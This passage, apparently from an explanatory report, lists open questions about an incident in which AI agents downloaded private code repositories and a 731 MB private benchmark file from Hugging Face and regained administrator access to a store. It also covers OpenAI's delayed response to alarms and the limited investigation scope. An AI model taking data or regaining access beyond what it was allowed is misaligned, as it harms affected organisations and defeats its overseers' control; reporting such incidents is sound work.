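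- **Exactly what left Hugging Face.** The company found no bulk extraction from its internal database in its network flow logs. As *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out, this doesn't mean that nothing left. OpenAI reports that agents downloaded four private code repositories and a private benchmark file of 731 MB.
- **Whether the message board was intact.** OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator access to the store. Wijk and colleagues saw no successful deletions and think it unlikely that agents changed much, but they had no transcripts from that day.
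- **Whether OpenAI should have acted sooner.** The company concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and it is still reviewing its process. The agreed scope of the METR and Redwood investigation excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and everything after 13 July. The public account of the alarms on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July therefore rests on OpenAI's word.
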